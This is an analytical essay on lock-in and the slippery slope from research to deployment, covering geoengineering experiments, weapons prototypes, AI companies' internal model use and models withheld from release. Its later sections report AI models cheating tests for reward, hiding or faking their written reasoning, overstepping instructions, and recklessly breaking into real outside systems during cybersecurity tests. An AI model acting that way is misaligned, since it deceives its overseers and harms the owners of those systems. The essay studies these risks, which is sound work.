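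The political theorist Catriona McKinnon is more concerned with lock-in, which an article on PreventionWeb defines as a society's dependence on a technology that has become too costly to abandon, even though alternatives may be better. McKinnon argues in *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in?* that the mechanisms of lock-in could start operating early in the research, and that this could recklessly endanger future people. She thinks targeted rules could slow or stop the process. Some advocates defend the research as a precaution against climate change, but McKinnon replies that it cannot count as one unless its rules include ways to detect and stop lock-in.

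Lock-in after deployment is easier to demonstrate than lock-in from research, because it follows from the physics. If a government cooled the planet for decades while greenhouse gases kept building up, and then suddenly stopped, temperatures would rise quickly. This effect, known as termination shock, makes a mistaken decision to deploy much worse than a decision to buy a bad missile, which the military can retire. But it doesn't make the mistaken decision more likely. To argue that research does, McKinnon needs the claim that research creates lock-in, and the evidence for that claim is weaker.

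Tang (2023), in *The Slippery Slopes of Climate Engineering Research*, complains that people use one phrase for several different processes, and separates five ways in which early research could lead to deployment:

- It makes the technology cheaper and better, and people become reluctant to waste what they have spent.
- It makes the idea seem normal and legitimate.
- It changes who has power, for instance by creating lobby groups.
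- It sets off hype.
- It moves development forward in small steps.

Tang claims only that nobody can rule these out for a technology with such large effects and such easy access, not that any of them will happen. In this scheme, a slippery slope is a process that may lead to a state of lock-in. Tang even thinks some short-term lock-in is better than leaving the processes unchecked, presumably because governments could choose and supervise it. The list is useful because an event can block one slope and help another. For example, canceling an experiment stops a small step toward working equipment, but the public argument over it may make the idea more familiar.

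### A risk that only has to be credible

Andow thinks Callies has refuted a version of the argument that its supporters don't need. Jamieson did once describe the path to deployment as "inexorable", but Andow finds it hard to take such claims literally. The real worry about momentum is that the decision to deploy would not respond enough to moral reasons against it. People might go ahead even if the research had turned up good grounds for stopping, which is the probability of unwanted use under another name. Andow's version runs as follows:

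1. There is a credible threat that a serious, unregulated research program would create this kind of momentum and end in catastrophe.
2. When something poses a credible threat of catastrophe, the right response is to take precautions, which can include not doing it.
3. So nobody should start such a program unless regulation can effectively limit the momentum.

The philosopher Hugh LaFollette suspects that people talk about slippery slopes when a plain causal argument would look weak. Nobody calls dropping a vase a slippery slope to breaking it. Andow replies that the phrase can express a considered view about what to do when outcomes are unpredictable. In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported "low agreement" on whether research would create a slippery slope. Andow thinks the panel addressed the wrong question, since experts can disagree about whether something will happen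 and still regard it as a credible threat.

Andow neither tries to show that the threat is credible nor defends the precautionary principle on which the argument depends. The principle may also apply to avoiding research, which Mark Symes, who directs ARIA's climate program, argues is dangerous too. In *Exploring Climate Cooling*, Symes (2026) points out that current policies would lead to at least 2.8°C of warming, and warns that without evidence somebody may deploy these technologies with no real public scrutiny. If both threats are credible, the principle cannot decide between researching and not researching by forbidding whatever is risky.

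Jamieson, McKinnon, Callies and Andow disagree less in practice than their arguments suggest, since all four leave room for research under suitable rules.

### Evidence against the slope

*‘Slippery slope’ or ‘uphill struggle’?* (Bellamy and Healey, 2018) reports on a one-day workshop in London where 16 experts imagined the next twenty years of research on four climate technologies. The experts foresaw so many technical, financial and political obstacles that Bellamy and Healey concluded that research faced an "uphill struggle". They thought governments should responsibly encourage research instead of mainly restraining it. One of the two groups that discussed stratospheric aerosol injection thought it was dangerous enough to rule out, and doubted that anyone would ever use it.

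The workshop collected expert opinions. Half of the technologies it covered were methods for removing carbon dioxide, which the experts expected to struggle without a high carbon price. Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) might not have that problem, because early studies suggested it would be cheap, though the experts thought those studies relied on questionable assumptions. They also imagined a small island state using SAI to protest rising seas, and thought China could deploy it at short notice.

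The experts expected interest in marine cloud brightening to grow only if climate negotiations failed, and they thought the same of other ways to reflect sunlight. Something like that may now be happening. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for a summit on intervening in the climate. Heatmap links the field's new openness to worsening forecasts and the United Nations' acknowledgment that limiting warming to 1.5°C is out of reach. If that is right, warming is creating much of the demand, and research may have less influence than either side thinks.

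Writing in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker (2021) argued from past experience, in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, that research need not lead to deployment. Their best example is ocean iron fertilization. Scientists had hoped that adding iron to the sea would make algae grow, and that some of the carbon the algae absorbed would sink when they died. Critics warned that field research would be a slippery slope to deployment. More than a dozen field experiments then cast doubt on whether the method worked and raised concerns about side effects, and policymakers turned to other ideas.

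In this case, research made deployment less likely. But the results were disappointing, so it did not test whether governments could refuse a method that worked when they had moral reasons to avoid it. Bodansky and Parker accept that research on stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) may turn out differently.

Britain's pause in solar geoengineering research, Bodansky and Parker's other example, is no longer good evidence that interest fades. In 2009 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, recommended £100 million of research on climate intervention. Britain funded three projects on solar geoengineering, let them end in 2014, and had not renewed them when Bodansky and Parker wrote. In spring 2025 ARIA announced 22 projects with £56.8 million in funding. This does not prove that the slippery slope exists, because Britain had resumed research without moving to deployment.

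Nobody has attempted large-scale deployment of solar geoengineering. This is weak evidence about what would happen once somebody had a complete system ready to deploy, because nobody has had one yet.

### Two canceled balloon tests

In 2012 a British project called Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) was preparing to pump water to a height of one kilometer through a hose held up by a helium balloon. The project wanted to test equipment that might one day spray particles much higher up; the water itself would have had no cooling effect. O’Loughlin and Visioni distinguish experiments that reduce uncertainty in climate models from feasibility tests, which show what a deployment would realistically look like. By that standard, the SPICE balloon experiment was mainly a feasibility test, which made it close to a capability demonstration.

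The main funder, a public research council, had made the trial depend on approval at a "stage gate", a safeguard that Callies recommends. According to Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*, the approval did not come and the team got tired of waiting. The project also had trouble over a patent on its method of delivering particles, which one team member and two others had applied for before anyone proposed SPICE. Nobody alleged wrongdoing, but some colleagues feared that opponents would accuse them of seeking profit. The team continued with laboratory work and simulations. As with many Pentagon technologies, inaction was enough to stop the trial, without anyone having to convince others that it was dangerous.

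Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was closer to pure science. The researchers wanted to release a tiny quantity of particles from a balloon and measure how they behaved. According to *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021), they planned a flight from Kiruna in northern Sweden in June 2021 only to test whether the balloon could carry the equipment. Indigenous and environmental groups objected to where the experiment might lead, and the organizers cancelled the flight. Bodansky and Parker say nobody thought the experiment itself posed any environmental risk.

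The team suspended work in August 2023, and its leader gave up the experiment the following March. Shaw and Stock, in *An Update on SCoPEx*, announced that Harvard would continue other research on solar geoengineering and expected to use the balloon platform for unrelated science. Temple (2024), in *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*, quotes the climate economist Gernot Wagner as saying that the effort had "widened the operating space for other, younger researchers". Wagner meant this as praise, but it also fairly describes what Tang calls normalization. If Wagner is right, the experiment made later ones easier to propose even though it never took place.

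Some of the people involved also continued their research. Matthew Watson, who led SPICE, now has ARIA funding to fly drones through volcanic plumes and study how the particles interact with the atmosphere. That work could inform a decision for or against deployment, but it also fits Jamieson's remark that scientists generally want their projects to continue.

### ARIA's outdoor experiments

ARIA separates research from deployment more firmly than DARPA does. In *Exploring Climate Cooling*, ARIA states that it is funding neither deployment nor "research to facilitate the deployment of such technologies". It wants to help the world make better-informed decisions, which "could include deciding not to use them".

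The program mostly pays for modeling, indoor experiments, monitoring, and studies of ethics and governance. Five projects involve outdoor experiments.

| Experiment | Place | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping seawater onto Arctic ice to thicken it | Northern Canada | Began in January |
| Spraying seawater to brighten clouds | Great Barrier Reef, Australia | Continues an earlier Australian project, with more outdoor tests planned |
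| Charging a patch of fog with electrodes on drones | UK | Equipment tests due in winter 2026, and the experiment itself a year later if approved |
| Spraying seawater to brighten clouds | UK | Will not start outdoors before 2028 |
| Exposing milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere in a container | UK or elsewhere | In planning, and will release nothing |

By June 2026 only the sea-ice team had run an outdoor experiment with ARIA's money. The agency requires every effect of an experiment to disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. Before an experiment starts, the team must consult local people, and independent experts must publish an assessment of its environmental and legal effects. Researchers must also publish their data and let others use their patents for research without charge. An outside committee reviews each plan and can criticize ARIA in public, but ARIA's *Oversight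 and governance* leaves the final decision to the agency, which itself wants the research done. Even so, these safeguards are much stronger than those for SPICE or a typical DARPA program.

In a 2025 letter to the Guardian, the climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann argued that even small trials "risk developing the technology somebody else" might use on a large scale, and named Musk, Trump and Putin as examples. O'Loughlin and Visioni quote the letter and reply that such critics overlook how small experiments can improve climate models.

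The same piece of equipment can serve both research and deployment. O'Loughlin and Visioni give the example of a nozzle for brightening clouds. Testing whether it can produce salt particles of the right size is a test of feasibility, but modelers can also use the result to decide which sizes to simulate. ARIA's British seawater project includes developing spray systems. The agency may sincerely want only the knowledge, but a working sprayer would be just as useful to someone who wanted to deploy it. Publishing the results makes the research more accountable but also easier to copy. ARIA's account of its purpose is therefore believable, but it does not establish that the research will leave the later decision about deployment unaffected.

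### Companies

Until recently, public institutions and nonprofits did most of this research, according to the German broadcaster DW. Two startups have since entered the field.

Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, is developing its own reflective particles. Hiar (2026), in *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*, reports that it has raised $75 million since 2023 and aims to make billions of dollars. According to Meyer (2025), its chief executive says it won't deploy the technology until governments authorize it. That is a private version of the neutrality claim, but SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* reports that Stardust plans to win government contracts to make, spread and monitor the particles. Its investors therefore have a financial interest in governments approving deployment before anyone has shown that it would be wise.

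Stardust has been slower to test outdoors than it first suggested. *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology* (Hiar and Mathiesen, 2025) reported in October 2025 that the company planned to test its particles inside an aircraft in the stratosphere the following April. SRM360 cites later reporting that Stardust has no current plans for outdoor tests. SRM360 also describes a 2023 investor presentation, according to which Stardust had already released test particles at low altitude. Stardust says these releases were equipment checks with materials such as the white smoke used in air shows.

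The other startup, Make Sunsets in California, did not wait for research results. It sells "cooling credits" and releases small amounts of sulfur dioxide from balloons. This is arguably deployment already, though far too small to affect the climate. The company has not been an obvious commercial success. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reported in December that it had 13 months of cash left.

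Supporters and opponents of public research each see these companies as proof that they were right. Bruggink, Low and colleagues, writing for the non-use campaign in *Solar geoengineering for profit*, ask why advocates of research are surprised that somebody wants to make money from solar geoengineering. Wagner, by contrast, had warned that responsible researchers who hold back leave room for irresponsible ones. The timing fits both accounts, since Stardust began raising money after decades of published research and while SCoPEx was stalled. Rising temperatures might have attracted investors regardless of what public researchers did.

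### Where research ends

*A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, September 2026) introduced a list of 45 research activities meant to establish whether the world could ever use stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) responsibly or should rule it out. The planners worked backward from that decision. This approach could provide sound grounds for refusing SAI, which sixty years of scattered papers have not done. It also gives the field a sequence of steps leading up to deployment, and each completed step will make stopping look more wasteful.

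O'Loughlin and Visioni accept that small trials can't resolve most uncertainties about the climate as a whole, such as the effect on monsoons, and that scientists must rely on models for these. The Air Force can watch a missile hit a target before deciding whether to buy any, but observing what decades of global cooling would do to the monsoon would require cooling the globe for decades. The first full demonstration of SAI would therefore also be its deployment.

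Governments could exploit the lack of an agreed line between research and deployment. ARIA funded three two-day crisis simulations in which 35 academics, campaigners and policy experts played governments and other parties. The players did not agree on how to govern SAI in any of them. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) reports that those playing states used the lack of an agreed line to protect their own experiments. A role-play is limited evidence about real governments, but the incentive is clear. A government that wanted to start cooling the planet could call the first several years an experiment and have a respectable scientific case for doing so.

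## AI companies: when building a model is already using it

A full demonstration of stratospheric cooling would itself be deployment. AI companies face a similar problem because a model becomes useful to the company that built it as soon as it works. Training produces a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. A company can therefore tell the public that it hasn't decided whether to release a model while its own staff use it to write software and plan experiments.

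*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, calls this internal deployment and defines it as making an AI system available only to the organization that develops it. If that counts as deployment, a company that uses a new model internally has already made one deployment decision, whether or not it later releases the model to customers.

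### What the companies have said

OpenAI has argued for years that releasing models helps make them safe. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a gradual transition to very capable AI was better than a sudden one because it would give people and governments time to understand the systems and write rules for them. OpenAI could also learn from its mistakes with weaker models before building stronger ones. By this argument, a company that builds in secret for years and then releases everything at once leaves society the least time to adapt.

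The argument works only if the harms of each release are small enough to correct and the public models are close to the best ones the company has. The second condition no longer holds. Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Experience with the public models is therefore a poorer guide to what comes next.

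OpenAI has become more cautious, though it still expects to release what it builds. In June 2026, Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organization with the power to slow the most advanced AI work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. In August, OpenAI paused parts of its work on a model called Astra over cybersecurity concerns, but Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the company said it would eventually release the model. OpenAI had apparently already decided to release Astra, though outsiders could still ask when and with what limits.

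Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, at first kept building a model more separate from releasing it. According to its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. The company argued that researchers need very capable models because some dangers may appear only in them. This reasoning is close to the neutrality claim, since it assumes that a company can build a powerful model to learn from it and then decline to sell it.

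In November 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility starts in training and includes how it uses models itself. Anthropic thereby concedes most of the case against the neutrality claim, but it still keeps some models internal. In August it disclosed a "Model 2" that it used heavily in its own work and did not plan to release, although the model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, its top model (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). The statement and the practice are consistent if Anthropic is as careful about its own use as it would be about a release, but outsiders have few ways to check.

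Google DeepMind has said less about the distinction. In September 2025 it announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that it would extend its safety reviews, which had covered external launches, to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The company therefore accepts that risk can begin before launch, at least for models with that ability.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has separated building AI from deploying it most completely. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two others in June 2024 to build a single product, a safe AI far more capable than people. It planned to "scale in peace", without racing to release interim products. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), SSI then published no research for two years, yet investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no revenue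 or product. A company can evidently raise money for years without releasing anything, though few founders have Sutskever's reputation.

Even Sutskever has moved toward OpenAI's position. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Marketing AI Institute, he said that "even in the straight shot scenario, you would still do a gradual release". He also said he now placed more importance on deploying AI gradually and in advance. By August 2026, his company, SSI, had raised $7 billion, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close.

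None of the four companies now defends a full separation between building a model and using it. OpenAI and SSI think people need experience of a model before they can judge it, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind accept that a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it.

### A model compared with a weapon prototype

| | Weapon prototype | Trained AI model |
|---|---|---|
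| From demonstration to first use | A service must find money, then develop and manufacture a usable version | The company runs the file it already has |
| Making another copy | Takes a factory, parts and workers | Takes a moment to copy the file, plus computers to run it |
| Value to the builder | A research agency has no use for a missile | Writes code and does research for the people who trained it |
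| Who decides on deployment | A military service, under a budget that Congress controls | The company that built it |
| After several years unused | The team has left and suppliers may have closed | The file still works |

The most important difference is that AI models have no separate production stage between demonstration and use. After Assault Breaker's successful test, the services still had years of development to pay for, and somebody could refuse at every step. Training a leading model is also very expensive, but the company spends most of that money before it knows exactly what the model can do, and using the model afterwards is cheap by comparison.

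Copying makes the difference larger, because a company can quickly run thousands of copies of a model, while the Air Force has to build each additional missile. In September 2026 OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reports in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents, which are models set to work on a task with little supervision, found the solution in 88 hours.

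The comparison has limits, because a company still has work to do before it can sell a model, such as testing it, adding safeguards and finding enough computers to serve customers. Like a follow-on program, this work gives people time to object. But the company can skip most of it when only its own staff will use the model, so the delay mainly affects outside customers. Computing power also limits internal use, because every machine running the new model for employees is unavailable for training or for paying customers.

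An AI company lacks the division of labor that Teller recommended, because the people who build the model, or their employers, also decide on its use. This has some advantages. The company knows its own tests in detail, whereas Pentagon officials often had to judge a weapon by its builders' account of it, and it will suffer if a bad release ruins its reputation. But the company collects the revenue and the research benefits while people outside it bear much of the possible harm, so, like the military service in the earlier example, it might gain from a model that leaves everyone else worse off.

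Its investors add to the pressure. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies trying to convince Wall Street they were growing fast while assuring governments their models were not too dangerous. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public. A research agency has no shareholders, and DARPA's managers do not personally profit when the Air Force buys a missile.

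### Why companies keep models inside

Stix and colleagues describe how a model used inside an AI company can differ from the same model on sale. The internal model may have fewer safeguards and more permissions. Employees and even other AI systems inside the company get access that nobody else has. The company can also assign the model to its most valuable work, above all AI research.

That last use gives a company a strong reason to deploy internally, because skilled AI researchers are scarce and expensive. If a model can do part of their work, the company can build a better model sooner, and that model can do more of the work. Stix and colleagues expect this loop to favor companies that are already ahead. They also expect companies to cut back outside releases to gain a competitive advantage, and think some models may only ever be used inside the company.

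They worry in particular that a model secretly pursuing its own goals might be put in charge of training its successors, or of the safety research meant to catch it. They also worry that a company might gain so much power through its private models that democratic governments could no longer check it, without the public having expected the change.

When they wrote, very little was public about how companies used their own models, so much of this was a forecast. The part about research has proved correct. The prediction that companies would reduce outside releases looks weaker so far, since OpenAI and Anthropic both continued to seek customers in 2026. The gap between their public and private models may be growing anyway, because a company can release new models steadily while keeping its best ones private.

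### Research at Anthropic

The best evidence on internal use comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

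The main measure was an internal index that combines scores on many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the growth rate as 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) explains that other reasonable ways of analyzing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation.

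Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a plausible reason, but the public has to rely on METR's judgment. Most of the tests also have clear right answers, so progress may be slower on work that doesn't.

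Somebody who looked only at released models could have missed the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that those models could be explained by a jump in one model, with no change in the underlying pace. The internal models make that explanation hard to sustain. This weakens the idea that society can wait for a release before deciding how to respond, because by then the company may have used the model to build a better one.

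Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help the researchers must be getting. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A model's ability depends on computing power and on better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, perhaps two to three times as fast.
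2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, multiplying the output by m without extra computers takes m² times the labor, or about four to nine times as much.
3. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, so keeping up the new pace takes still more. Cotra's rough guess is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated that internal models made them about twelve times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure. But employees' guesses about their own productivity are weak evidence, and the second step depends heavily on its assumption about how much labor counts relative to computers. If labor counted for two thirds and computers for one third, the same improvement in methods would take only about three to five times the labor.

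METR's figures give a rough idea of how much research speed a company would now lose by refusing to use AI. Suppose the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. If Anthropic stopped using AI in its research, its pace would fall from 2 to about 1.2 times the old rate, a cut of 40 percent. It would lose less if it gave up only its unreleased models and used the public ones. Even so, a company in a race would find it hard to accept a large part of that loss. Its dependence on the models is the milder kind of foreclosure, and it developed without the company ever deciding to release them.

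Anthropic's formal judgment lagged behind its use of its models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Staff had been working with these tools for months when Anthropic said, in an amended securities filing on 10 November, that it had met its threshold for such acceleration. It based that judgment on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

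OpenAI is moving the same way. In September it said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). Axios also reports that, earlier, one of OpenAI's models had helped to train itself and Anthropic's Cowork product had built itself.

### Effects outside the company

The results of unreleased models can also reach the public before the models do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Mills adds that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other mathematical results. Mathematicians can use these proofs without being able to use the models to find more, and they had no say in whether a private company should settle their field's best-known problems.

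These proofs also served as capability demonstrations. Rivals learned what was possible without seeing how the models worked, much as Soviet scientists did from the first hydrogen bomb test. The rivals were already trying to build stronger models, so nobody can say how much difference the news made.

Tests of models also caused direct harm. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Google and Meta confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests.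 One of the most serious cases was an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mills attributes it to unreleased models, and METR investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved in that incident.

These cases undermine the assumption that testing is a safe step before deployment. They do not show that testing must harm outsiders, because companies can fix configuration errors. The Air Force chose its target when it fired its anti-satellite missile in 1985, whereas the companies running these tests did not know that outsiders were involved, and the outsiders had not agreed to take part.

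### Keep models inside, or stop training them?

By November 2026, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted their companies could safely release their newest models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some wanted to reserve future top models for internal use, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones.

Besides misuse by customers, they feared that the models themselves would deceive researchers. Models learn partly by trial and error, with rewards for passing tests, and the more capable ones have become better at cheating to earn them. Researchers used to watch for this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version of it. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact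 be able to trick us successfully".

Anonymous sources who talk to a reporter are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the article cannot show how common these views are. Some interviewees thought the problems were fixable. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

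Keeping a model inside the company helps a great deal if the main danger is that customers will use it to attack computer systems. It also stops competitors from training their own systems on the model's answers. If the danger is that the model deceives its supervisors, internal use may be worse than release, because the model would work on the company's own code and on the model's successors. Keeping models inside does nothing about Stix and colleagues' second worry, that a company could become too powerful in private. OpenAI's old argument for gradual release is another objection, because the public would have no experience of the systems that were changing its world.

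The employees who want to stop training have the more consistent position if they believe the models can't be controlled. They want the decision made before the capability exists, as the opponents of the balloon experiments did. But if training stops, nobody gets the proofs, the medical research or whatever people could have learned from the model about its dangers, and a less careful company may train a similar one. Anthropic's delay shows that a company can hold back at this stage, though Anthropic only postponed the training.

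### What carries over from weapons

The Pentagon most often refused a technology by doing nothing, which hardly works inside an AI company. Unlike many successful Pentagon demonstrations, a new model has committed users from the first day, because the people who trained it already use it. Somebody would have to tell them to stop. Inaction can still hold up an outside release, because releasing a model takes work.

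Advocates of using a new capability are in a stronger position at AI companies than at the Pentagon. DARPA had to lobby for a bigger hypersonics effort, but AI companies already want faster research. Skeptics are better placed too, because AI companies employ people to study what a model might do in the world, who can examine the model itself. It isn't clear how often the skeptics win. Several employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

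A company's research plans are loosely equivalent to military doctrine. When OpenAI made an automated research intern its goal, it planned to use the model internally before the model existed. The Air Force similarly approved ARRW, its hypersonic glide missile, before the demonstrator had flown. Such plans are easier to change than an alliance's war plan, but a company that has organized its staff and computers around automated researchers would have to reorganize both.

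A model has many uses, so a company can permit some and refuse others, which is harder with a missile. OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. Anthropic released a version of Mythos with added safeguards two months after calling an earlier version too dangerous for the public, according to Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*. Partial refusals like these give a company more freedom than the Pentagon usually had. They also make refusing a model altogether less likely, since some profitable use will nearly always look safe enough.

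A refusal is also easier to reverse than it was with the Amber drone, which almost disappeared along with its maker. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model it has "deployed for significant internal use", for as long as the company exists. It did so partly to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". The company can therefore decide years later, under different managers or greater financial pressure, to release a model it had used only internally, without rebuilding it.

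## Models held back from release, and what happened next

A withheld model is a trained AI model that its developer delays, restricts or declines to release, sometimes because a government has told it to. The decision can change as long as the developer keeps the weights. The table lists eleven withheld models.

| Held back | Model | Reason | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Spam and fake news | Nine months | Release in stages |
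| Spring 2022 | Anthropic's first Claude | Reluctance to speed up AI progress | About a year | Release once rivals' public models were closer |
| February 2023 | Meta's LLaMA, for researchers only | Misuse | About a week | Leak |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's downloadable model | More safety tests | Under a month | Release |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos Preview | Cyberattacks | Two months | Release of a version with added safeguards |
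| June 2026 | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Government order | 19 days | Return to customers |
| June 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Government request | Two or three weeks | General release |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Cyberattacks | 27 days | Release with limits |
| By September 2026 | An unnamed OpenAI model | Part in a real intrusion | Not released | OpenAI deactivated it |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's "Model 2" | None known | No release planned | Heavy internal use |
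| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and overstepping instructions | Not released | A successor came out after 50 days |

### Before 2026

GPT-2 could write passable news stories, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for spam and fake news. It published a small version in February 2019, then larger ones, and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two young researchers had built and published their own copy. The delay gave OpenAI some evidence about misuse, but the smaller versions were a limited guide to how people would misuse the full one.

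Anthropic explained in its *Core Views on AI Safety* that it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Anthropic had held Claude back to avoid speeding up AI progress, but this helped less once other companies had released their own systems.

Meta gave LLaMA's weights to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download. This is an extreme case of foreclosure, because Meta could not have retrieved the copies. But Meta does not seem to have regretted the leak much, since it offered the next version for free download that July.

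In July 2025, OpenAI indefinitely postponed its first downloadable language model since GPT-2. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes the company's explanation that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." OpenAI released the model in August, less than a month after the postponement, having retrained a copy for harmful tasks to see how dangerous it could become.

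### The government withdraws two Anthropic models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company gave the model only to selected organizations, which could use it to find and fix flaws before attackers did. A version with added safeguards followed two months later. The delay had a purpose, since the safeguards addressed a specific worry, but Anthropic itself judged whether they were good enough.

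The government soon disagreed with Anthropic about its next releases, Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The department used export controls, which can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), so it shut off both models for everybody that night.

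A few days before the end of June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some users. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's 30 June letter telling Anthropic that it no longer needed a license. Customers began regaining access to the models the next day.

The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic added more safeguards in between, but 18 days is a short time to make a dangerous model safe. Either the problem was fairly small, or the government accepted more risk at the end of June than at the beginning, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

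The episode is good evidence against the strongest form of foreclosure. These models were already on sale, and Anthropic was still able to withdraw them within hours because they ran on computers it controlled. Nobody could have recalled a fielded missile so quickly. But a withdrawal is much harder to maintain than to start, because every customer who had begun to rely on the models had a reason to want them back.

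Anthropic objected mainly to the method. In the statement that EIN Presswire quotes, the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts". In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised other developers to consider whether they too needed a way to check who their users were.

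### A request to OpenAI

The government acted earlier with GPT-5.6. On 24 June Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that officials wanted the model released first to a short list of trusted partners, with the government "approving access customer by customer". This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy.

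The restriction did not last long. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* dates the general release of GPT-5.6 to nearly two months before GPT-6 Astra's on 3 September, which means early July. In that time, trusted partners could fix some of their own security flaws but could not have done much about everyone else's.

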